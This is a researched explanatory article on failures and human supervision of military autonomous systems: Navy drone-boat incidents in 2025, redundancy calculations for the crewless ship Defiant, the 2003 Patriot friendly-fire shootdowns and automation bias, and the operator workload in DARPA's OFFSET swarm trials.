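The Navy's main small boat is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which is about 5 metres long and built by BlackSea Technologies. Saronic, a rival, makes a larger boat called the Corsair. A boat's builder does not necessarily supply the software that steers it. For the GARC, the Navy tested autonomy software from Anduril and from L3Harris, an older defence contractor.

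### Three failures off California

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a November Wall Street Journal report by Holliday and colleagues, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. More than a dozen stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. They became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel towed boats to shore through the night until nine the next morning.

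The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors disagreed in a routine follow-up report. They cited continuous safety violations, accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately.

In a blog post responding to the press coverage, Anduril wrote, "We do fail … a lot," and said that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests and that competitors had supplied the stories. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor's *Anduril CEO* that incumbents were "gonna fight dirty". The sailors who complained about how the company handled safety were not competitors, though rivals may well have talked to reporters. Accepting frequent failure in testing is a reasonable policy, but a count of tests doesn't show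 how large each failure was, because a night on which more than a dozen boats stop counts as one failed test.

The second incident came closest to killing someone. On 23 June, support boats were towing GARCs, with the GARCs' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off, out of Channel Islands Harbor. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), one GARC running L3Harris software then went into autonomous mode. This mode required it to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, including the support boat towing it.

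The drone sped off with the tow rope still attached, then repeatedly accelerated and slowed as it crossed back and forth in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control of it. The towboat capsized and threw him into the water. The drone then turned round and came towards the overturned boat at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain, who was towing another GARC, put his own vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked him up. The incident lasted three minutes.

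In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said the drone boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The organization would not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command. Manson writes that a safety investigation traced the command to an operator on the dock, who accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. Afterwards, the boats were given a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

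These fixes address the slip on the dock but not the 80-metre rule. Designers wrote that rule to prevent collisions and assumed the boat would be free to move away. The rule is sensible in open water, but it probably made things worse while the boat was attached to a rope.

In July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The two boats were from Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed, hitting a wave and riding up.

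Neither the two companies nor the Navy would comment to Reuters. A person with direct knowledge told the news agency that the June and July incidents both resulted from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This account comes from one anonymous source, and it doesn't explain why the second boat in the July incident failed to steer around the first, which matters more than the stall itself because boats often stall. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

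### When stopping is dangerous

A factory robot's fail-safe response to a fault is nearly always to stop. The boats in May did much the same, going to idle when they received inputs they could not accept. Idling would have been a sound response for one boat in empty water.

Stopping is less safe when boats travel in a group. A GARC cruises at 22 knots, or about 11 metres per second. If it is 200 metres behind a boat that stalls, it has 18 seconds to detect the obstacle and turn. If its sensors detect the stalled boat only at 80 metres, it has seven seconds to turn. A one-knot current would also carry the stalled boat ten nautical miles in ten hours, possibly out of a closed test area and into a shipping lane.

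Designers can choose among four responses, and each depends on different parts of the boat still working.

| Response | What must still work | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Only the means of cutting the engine | Under tow, in harbour, in empty water | The boat drifts, blocks others or falls into enemy hands |
| Return | Engine, steering, navigation, collision avoidance, enough fuel | A lost link far from shore | A long trip through traffic with nobody watching |
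| Loiter (circle in a set area) | Engine, steering, collision avoidance, rough navigation | Short interruptions | Fuel runs down, and an enemy can find the boat |
| Continue | Everything the task needs | A narrow channel or a busy lane | The fault may be in the sensors that the boat is relying on |

Returning can be risky because the distances are long. The GARC has a range of 700 nautical miles, so it can go out at most 350 before it must turn back, and from there the trip home takes 16 hours at 22 knots. If the link to the operator has failed, the boat has to avoid fishing vessels by itself for all that time. If thirty boats lose their links together and all head for the same harbour entrance, they also have to avoid one another.

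Loitering might have been better in May, because the boats' engines and steering presumably still worked and a boat under way can get out of another's path. This works only if the software that steers the boat around obstacles is separate from the software that has just rejected its inputs. Similarly, the backup controllers in run-time assurance must not depend on the part that failed.

In June, by contrast, stopping was the right response, and the captain had no way to order it. So the right response depends on where the boat is and what has broken. An engineer could program a sequence in which the boat first leaves the shipping lane, then circles while it waits for instructions, and finally stops, switches on its lights and broadcasts its position. But each step adds software to test, and if the software misidentifies the fault, it could start the wrong step. Stopping requires almost nothing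 on the boat to be working, which is a good reason for designers to keep choosing it.

The choice between stopping a faulty boat and letting it keep going is harder when the boat carries a warhead. If it stops and drifts, it endangers anyone who comes across it, including the sailors sent to tow it in, but if it keeps going, it may hit the wrong ship.

### What Replicator delivered, and the boats since

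Replicator had hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, far short of the thousands it had promised, according to Manson. She adds that its creators were still uncomfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel, let alone sending one to coordinate with others or carry out an attack plan. The Navy's drone-boat procurement office was under review by then, and Reuters reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steven Feinberg had questioned whether some of its purchases were cost-effective. Congress had nevertheless approved almost $5 billion for maritime autonomous systems that July.

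The embarrassing failures of 2025 happened in tests, which a Pentagon spokesperson described as "competitive and iterative". Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do. That is a fair defence of failures during testing, but it is weakened by the programme's self-imposed two-year deadline for thousands of machines, which left little time to learn between tests.

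The boats have performed better since. On 8 June 2026 the Navy used a Corsair to rescue two crew members of an Apache helicopter that had come down near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Walsh's *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool* (2026). The following month US Central Command sent three Corsairs against a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) describes this as the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. The Navy was not controlling the Corsairs, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026).

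On 17 July, during an exercise off Hawaii, a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the side of the USS Peleliu, a decommissioned assault ship. The explosion left a large hole at the waterline. From a range too dangerous for a camera crew, a second GARC filmed the strike and the missile hits that followed.

These are real achievements, especially the rescue. But they are single successes, and without a published count of missions or breakdowns they cannot show whether the boats now stall less often. They are also limited evidence of autonomy, because an operator can drive a GARC by hand or give it a target to follow by radar, and an empty hulk does not manoeuvre or shoot back. Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, who commands the unit, told The Wall Street Journal in June that "we don't even know where we're going to take it yet".

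The Navy is moving to bigger vessels. In September 2026 it ordered 30 medium-sized drone ships, in a field where it has "persistently struggled", according to *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* (Trevithick, 2026). A month later a drone vessel was on its first deployment, according to *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026). A ship in mid-ocean has to keep itself running because it can't be towed as easily as a small boat that breaks down near its base.

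### A ship with no room for a crew

Serco built the USX-1 Defiant for DARPA's No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme. It is 180 feet (55 metres) long and weighs 240 tonnes without its load. Earlier drone ships were often "optionally manned", so they kept bunks, corridors and handrails for people who might come aboard. Defiant's designers left out every provision for people. According to DARPA (2025), the hull is only as wide as its largest piece of machinery requires because it has no passageways.

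A narrower hull moves through the water more easily and costs less. DARPA says Defiant can work normally in sea state 5, with waves up to about 4 metres, and can survive much higher seas and resume work once the storm has passed. Because the hull is simple, yards that normally service yachts and tugs can maintain it.

But a ship without a crew has nobody aboard to maintain it, and Greg Avicola, the programme's manager, has said that this makes reliability the hardest problem. DARPA's stated aim is for the ship to spend up to one year at sea without human intervention.

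To refuel Defiant, a crewed ship alongside passes over a line and then a probe, which has to lock into Defiant's receiver with no deckhand there to guide it. DARPA tested the equipment on two other drone ships in December 2024 and on Defiant in September 2025, pumping water instead of fuel.

DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* is a running log of Defiant's trials. The ship left Washington State on 4 September 2025 and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme, California, in five days, averaging about 9 knots. There it docked and undocked several times under its own control, made high-speed turns and reached nearly 20 knots. It then sailed another 1,000 miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month. Engineers worked through the winter to improve its reliability and robustness. In late March 2026 it was in final acceptance trials for changes to its navigation, perception and machinery-control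 software.

That is a good start for a prototype but far from the goal, since five days is 1.4 percent of a year. The schedule had also slipped. WorkBoat's *DARPA launches NOMARS warship USX-1 Defiant* (2025) reported that a demonstration lasting several months was planned for spring 2025. The winter's work may have fixed any problems the September voyages revealed, but engineers did that work in port.

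### Three generators

Ships without a repair crew usually rely on redundancy, which means carrying duplicates of vital parts so that a spare can take over. DARPA's log does not list which of Defiant's machines have duplicates, but a hypothetical crewless ship might need one working generator and carry three.

Suppose a generator fails on average once in 2,000 running hours, its mean time between failures. If it is equally likely to fail in any hour, the probability that it survives t hours is

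P = e^(−t/2,000)

where e is about 2.718. For a 30-day voyage, t is 720 hours, so P = e^(−0.36), or about 70 percent. Nobody would send a ship out for a month on those odds.

With three generators running, each has a 30.2 percent chance of failing during the month. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the others more likely, the chance that all three fail is 0.302 × 0.302 × 0.302, or about 2.8 percent. The chance that at least one lasts the month is therefore about 97 percent.

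A crew would do much better with the same machines because an engineer could repair a failed generator at sea, while on the crewless ship it stays failed until the ship reaches port. If the repair takes eight hours, each of the other two generators has only a 0.4 percent chance of failing before it is finished, and both will fail during about one in 60,000 repairs.

After a year, or 8,760 hours, the probability that at least one of the imaginary ship's three generators is still running is about 4 percent. To get back to 97 percent, each generator would have to average about 24,300 hours between failures, or nearly three years of continuous running. Running one generator at a time and keeping the others switched off would raise the probability to only 19 percent, even if idle generators never wore out and always started. A ship meant to spend a year alone therefore needs much more reliable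 machinery, since a few extra copies of ordinary machinery are not enough.

Even the 97 percent figure for a month holds only if the generators fail independently. Contaminated fuel or a blocked cooling-water intake can stop all three at once if they share it, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures are common-cause and the rest are independent. The chance of a common-cause failure within 720 hours is then 1 − e^(−0.036), or 3.5 percent, while the chance that all three fail separately drops slightly, to 2.1 percent. The combined chance of losing all power is 5.6 percent, about twice what it would be if all failures were independent.

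| Generators | Chance of losing all power in 30 days, independent failures | Same, if a tenth of failures hit every generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4.1% |

A fourth generator cuts the risk by more than two thirds in the middle column and by about a quarter in the last column. The risk never drops below 3.5 percent, however many generators the ship carries, because extra generators do not help against a fault that stops all of them. After the third generator, a second fuel tank or a separate water intake is a better use of money.

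A software fault can disable several machines at once, a problem known as common-cause failure. Two generators from the same factory wear slightly differently, so they rarely break in the same hour, but two copies of a program will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. If one program controls all three of a ship's generators and wrongly registers a temperature as dangerously high, it may shut them all down even though nothing is wrong with them.

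The same reasoning applies to a fleet. Part of the appeal of many cheap boats is that the fleet can lose a few to enemy action or bad luck and still complete the mission. Suppose that each of the 30 boats in May had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping that night. Three would stop on average, and the chance of 13 or more stopping would be about two in a million. The boats that idled almost certainly shared a cause, and the sailors' demand that somebody correct the software configuration suggests that the cause lay there.

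A navy could put different software on different boats, so that one bad configuration wouldn't stop them all. It would then have to train operators on each system and make each kind of boat predictable to the others. In 2025 the Navy was running software from several companies on boats built by others, and communication between the software and the boats was one of the things that failed.

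## Patriot air defence in 2003 and the limits of human supervision

A Patriot air defence battery has a crew to stop its software from acting on a mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, crews twice failed to do this, and Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between these incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery and damaged its radar.

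### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station in which two soldiers watch screens. For each object the radar detects, the computer keeps a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and direction. It compares the track with stored rules for different threats. For example, a very fast object falling steeply may be a ballistic missile, and one heading straight for the battery may be an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions. The computer then displays the track as a symbol for the type of object it has inferred.

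The battery can also send a coded radio query, which a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. This system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), can identify only friends, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply, just as an enemy missile does not.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so it launches a missile if the crew hesitates. Under US policy, Patriot in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Hawley adds that this mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which the operators can influence the computer's reasoning.

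Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step of an engagement. The Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this, but says it had no effect.

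### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

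The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry that found eight contributory factors, including the classification rule. The rule was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made it so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted it. In the inquiry's view, the rule should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. A narrower rule could have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but it would probably have prevented the loss of this aircraft.

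The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted identification query, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. If the transponder had no power, it presumably could not have answered either query, so the missing codes may have mattered less than the fault.

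The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, and could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore did not have the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a returning British aircraft. Planners had set the Tornado's route home without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were and which way their missiles pointed.

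Finally, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The transponder did contribute, but a tighter rule or a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft anyway.

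### The F-16

On 24 March an F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot fired a radar-homing missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* dates the incident to 25 March and reports that the pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system.

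There is less evidence about the battery's part. Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, while the Pentagon's later review describes only the pilot's mistake. In either case, a human, the pilot, made the decisive identification, from a warning that presumably indicated a radar but not whose it was. The American pilot's anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot radar a day after a Patriot crew had mistaken a Tornado for that type of missile.

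### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army put Patriot launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still process a target, but no launcher would fire until somebody returned it to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which reached the same conclusion. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and judged that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

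But Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference involving the radars. Interference can cause false readings on several radars at once, so the second battery's report may have added very little evidence to the first.

According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered two missiles fired. But Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to find, so its seeker picked up the F/A-18. Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement as a safeguard, but under it an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire.

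Hawley's version explains more because it accounts for how an interceptor aimed at a missile hit an aircraft. It also fits *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Texas television journalist who had travelled with one of the batteries. His sources said that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery. A further page of data would have shown whether the object was moving like a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could look at it. Riggs had left the unit by then and relied on unnamed sources. No recording can settle the question because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

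Investigators also differed over blame. NBC News reported in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unwarranted. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Reviewers may have rejected the board's recommendation.

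The Army had received warnings. CBS News reports friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot with simulated missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. A battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report cited by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed all three incidents and identified three general shortfalls. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The air defence systems did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The largely automatic operating procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a war with few of them.

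Better links between units would help only while they work. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in the Red Sea. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that key systems had been failing consistently for weeks beforehand.

### 41,000 sorties and nine missiles

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the 2003 war, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. No Iraqi aircraft flew, according to the Los Angeles Times.

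Patriot crews therefore had the same problem as drone software that looks for a few military trucks among many civilian vehicles, but with far more lopsided numbers. Let f be the chance that the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile at some point during a sortie, and assume that it recognises all nine real missiles. Then

share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 41,000·f)

| Chance of a false alarm per sortie | Expected false alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
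|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

At one false alarm per 1,000 sorties, the odds are more than four to one that an object with a missile symbol is friendly. This estimate is generous to the system because some 60 Patriot units were deployed, so several could observe the same aircraft and each could misclassify it. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. The estimate also leaves out the many false tracks in 2003 that did not come from any aircraft.

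Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have a 95 percent chance of ending without a shoot-down, and testers could easily conclude that the problem did not exist. The exercises before the war nevertheless produced simulated shoot-downs, so the Army had clearer warning than this rate would suggest.

The crew's job is to catch the classifier's errors. The second row of the table has 41 false alarms. If operators reject 99 percent of them and let every engagement of a real missile proceed, an average of 0.4 false alarms end in a launch, and 96 percent of launches are at real missiles. If operators have learned to trust the symbol and reject only 10 percent, about 37 false alarms end in a launch, and only a fifth of launches are at real missiles. The second crew contributes almost nothing, and to do better it needs information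 that the classifier has not already used, or time to see whether the track changes.

Some crews did use such information in 2003. According to Riggs, a battery about 100 miles south of the one that fired saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change to that of a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The Defense Science Board recommended that friendly aircraft return along agreed safe corridors. A crew that saw a missile symbol in one of these corridors would then have a reason to doubt it before having to act.

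### Vigilance and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who then led the Army's study of the human side of the incidents.

Hawley holds that people are very poor at supervisory control, which means watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Watching for a rare event is tiring, and attention declines when nothing happens for hours. A person who has not been handling the system also notices trouble later and takes longer to work out what is going on. Operators learn to skip checks after long runs of correct results. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if it satisfies the rule of "positive human control"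 that governed Patriot. That rule is similar to the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in today's Directive 3000.09.

He bases this on decades of observation and on earlier research into automation, including the literature he had summarised in 1992. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) later published a paper under the same title, *The Human Side of Automation*. His warning is more credible because he issued it before the incidents. But the two shoot-downs are stronger evidence of misplaced trust than of lapses of attention. Both crews were paying close attention to a symbol that was wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, queried it and acted within a minute, and the soldiers near Karbala were on high alert for missiles with chemical warheads.

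Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Training had strengthened it. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skills in tracking friendly and enemy aircraft had deteriorated.

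Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on about 9,000 adults in nine countries and published the results in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from either a human or an AI, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent they made the adviser sound. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and a person's general trust in AI also mattered.

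Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advisers at random, so differences between the human and AI versions are good evidence of how people treat the source of advice. But they could not randomly assign knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about it may also differ in education or caution. The curve therefore does not prove that teaching people more about AI would make them less gullible.

These volunteers were in a very different position from a missile crew. They had no training on the system and no commander, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also faced one identification after another, so the experiment offers little evidence about the 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom. It gives some reason to worry about soldiers who have had a short course and feel that they understand the machine, which is close to Hawley's complaint about Patriot training. But it does not show what proportion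 of false missile symbols a trained crew would reject, which is the figure needed for the calculation above.

Measuring that would require testing real crews in long simulated shifts, with a few false tracks among the true ones. Building such a simulation was hard in 2003. Riggs watched the trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, explain that he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice.

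The Army has since changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews to question the computer's classification. It also added oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley welcomed these changes, but in 2017 he wrote that courses were not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted. His view is in some tension with the Defense Science Board's main remedy, which was to give operators more control. If people supervise badly, a larger supervisory role could give them more chances to fail. Hawley's solution is to build crews' expertise through difficult cases and let them learn by experience when to trust the system.

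### When there is no time to check

The first argument for automatic mode is Patriot's record against the nine Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful, based on evidence from other sensors, and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at a single base, but those were the totals at the base, and the missile would not necessarily have hit them all.

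Patriot's record is a reason to be cautious about such claims. After the 1991 war, the Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then cut the number to 24, and the head of a congressional inquiry said the best evidence supported no more than four. The 2003 result is more believable because sensors outside the Patriot system observed the engagements, but the full report is secret. The board also noted that the 2003 missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds, did not break up in flight.

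Even so, requiring human approval for every shot can make a defence too slow. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific permission. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

The problem is worse when many missiles arrive at once. If 20 arrive within a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each track, two operators working separately can check eight. In semi-automatic mode, the other 12 would go unopposed. The false-alarm problem nearly disappears in such a raid, because almost every missile symbol is real. With 20 missiles and 20 friendly aircraft, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces an average of 0.02 false alarms. Despite his doubts, Hawley accepts that defence against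 a mass attack requires a high degree of automation, and that operators who trust it too little can also get people killed.

Letting the machine engage missiles by itself while requiring a person's approval for aircraft would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the computer had labelled both as missiles. Keeping the battery in semi-automatic mode and switching to automatic when a mass attack begins suits the arithmetic better, but somebody has to recognise the attack, probably from the same radar picture. On 3 April 2003, the day after White's death, the screen of the battery that had shot him down showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire. According to Riggs's sources, its officers held their fire because they no longer trusted the system, and what looked like missiles were probably friendly aircraft.

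## One operator and a hundred robots in DARPA's swarm trials

In November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, one person in a virtual-reality headset directed dozens of small drones and wheeled robots. By comparison, two soldiers in a control station supervise a single Patriot battery. The exercise was the last in OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme that DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021 and the best-documented field test of swarm supervision. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the people who wore the headset and answered the title's question with an emphatic yes. Their data support a narrower answer, because some of the hundred robots existed only in software and other people did part of the supervising.

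### The mock town

DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes six exercises of increasing difficulty. The aim was to let a small infantry unit send up to 250 robots into a city, where buildings block sight and radio signals. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built its own system and tested it in towns where the Army practises urban fighting. Adams and her co-authors belonged to the Raytheon team.

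That team used commercial machines costing about $750 to $3,900 each. The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Every machine sent its position over a mobile-phone network to a central computer called the dispatcher. A machine lost contact when a building came between it and the network's base station.

DARPA put printed tags, a kind of barcode, on walls, roofs and boxes around the town. Some represented enemy fighters, bombs or civilians, and others held clues to the location of an important target. The robots had to find the clues, find the target and then secure it. Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter that could disable a robot that came too close. A disabled robot could still move but could not continue its mission until it visited a "medic".

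The tags let the teams concentrate on handling large numbers of robots, but they also removed the hardest part of a real mission, which is deciding whether a figure in a doorway is a fighter or a resident. The robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table, so the commander never had to make that decision. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition would produce false identifications, which could add to the commander's work.

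### Orders to groups

The commander rarely steered individual machines. The headset showed a model of the town, and the commander gave orders with hand controllers and menus rather than by speaking, which language models now allow. If the commander pointed at a building and chose "Surveil", the dispatcher would pick nearby drones with suitable cameras. Each drone would plan its own route, climb above the rooftops, fly to the building and descend to read the tags on the walls. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically.

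The team called such orders tactics. DARPA compares a mission to a game and tactics to its plays, which use the robots' basic behaviours and skills. Before a mission, the team combined many tactics into a plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. The commander could also choose robots one at a time, which gave more control but took longer. One commander called this tedious and error-prone.

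### How many flew

On 16 November, with senior visitors watching, the team put 91 physical robots in the launch area and tried to send them all out at once. The commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once, and the tags soon disabled a large number. The team then added 30 simulated robots. The log records 103 different robots deployed, which is over one hundred only because it includes simulated ones.

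The next day the team planned to use 118 physical robots, but the phone network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half. When the team launched a mission with 81 physical and 30 simulated robots, drones of the oldest model began falling. Adams and colleagues think gusts of up to 28 miles per hour probably tilted the drones past a set limit, after which they stopped correcting themselves. Colleagues urged the commander to order the remaining drones back, but for several minutes the commander received no position data and could not do so.

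On 18 November two commanders shared the work. They had 140 physical and 50 simulated robots and deployed 110 in all while the network repeatedly failed. At one point a commander ordered five drones to attack a target that several robots had to reach together, but only one took off.

In these trials, losing one drone mattered little because the dispatcher could send another. But whenever the network failed, the team had to restart every vehicle, which stopped everything. This was a common-cause failure, like contaminated fuel that stops all of a ship's generators.

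### Eleven machines per operator

A simple estimate of how many machines one person can handle is known as fan-out. Suppose a robot can work alone for a time T before it needs its operator, and each interaction takes a time I. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to T/I others. Adding the first robot gives

machines per operator = T/I + 1

If a robot can be left alone for five minutes and each interaction takes thirty seconds, one operator can keep 10 + 1 = 11 robots working. With a twelfth robot, a full round of interactions takes six minutes, but each robot needs attention every five and a half, so each stands idle for half a minute per round.

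An operator who spends thirty seconds on each interaction could supervise a hundred robots only if each robot could run unattended for 49.5 minutes, which is longer than OFFSET's drones could stay in the air.

A hundred machines that each need one minute of attention an hour will overload a single operator. After an hour, the operator has dealt with 60 of them and 40 are still waiting. The operator can ignore some requests or approve them without reading them properly, which invites automation bias.

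An operator who has enough time on average can still respond too late. If 50 machines each need one minute of help an hour, helping them all takes 50 minutes. But if a gust of wind makes 20 of them need help at the same time, the last one waits 19 minutes, and a drone's battery may run out before then.

Group orders reduce the time the operator spends on each robot. A thirty-second order that sends out ten robots takes three seconds per robot, and an operator who can manage eleven groups of ten can manage 110 robots. This works only while the robots behave as a group, because a drone that gets stuck usually needs attention by itself. The operator's limit then depends more on how often things go wrong than on the number of robots. A hundred drones that each fly for 15 minutes could make up to 400 flights an hour. If one flight in 20 needs a minute of individual attention, the operator spends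 20 minutes an hour on problems. If one in four does, the total is again 100 minutes.

### Measuring the commander's workload

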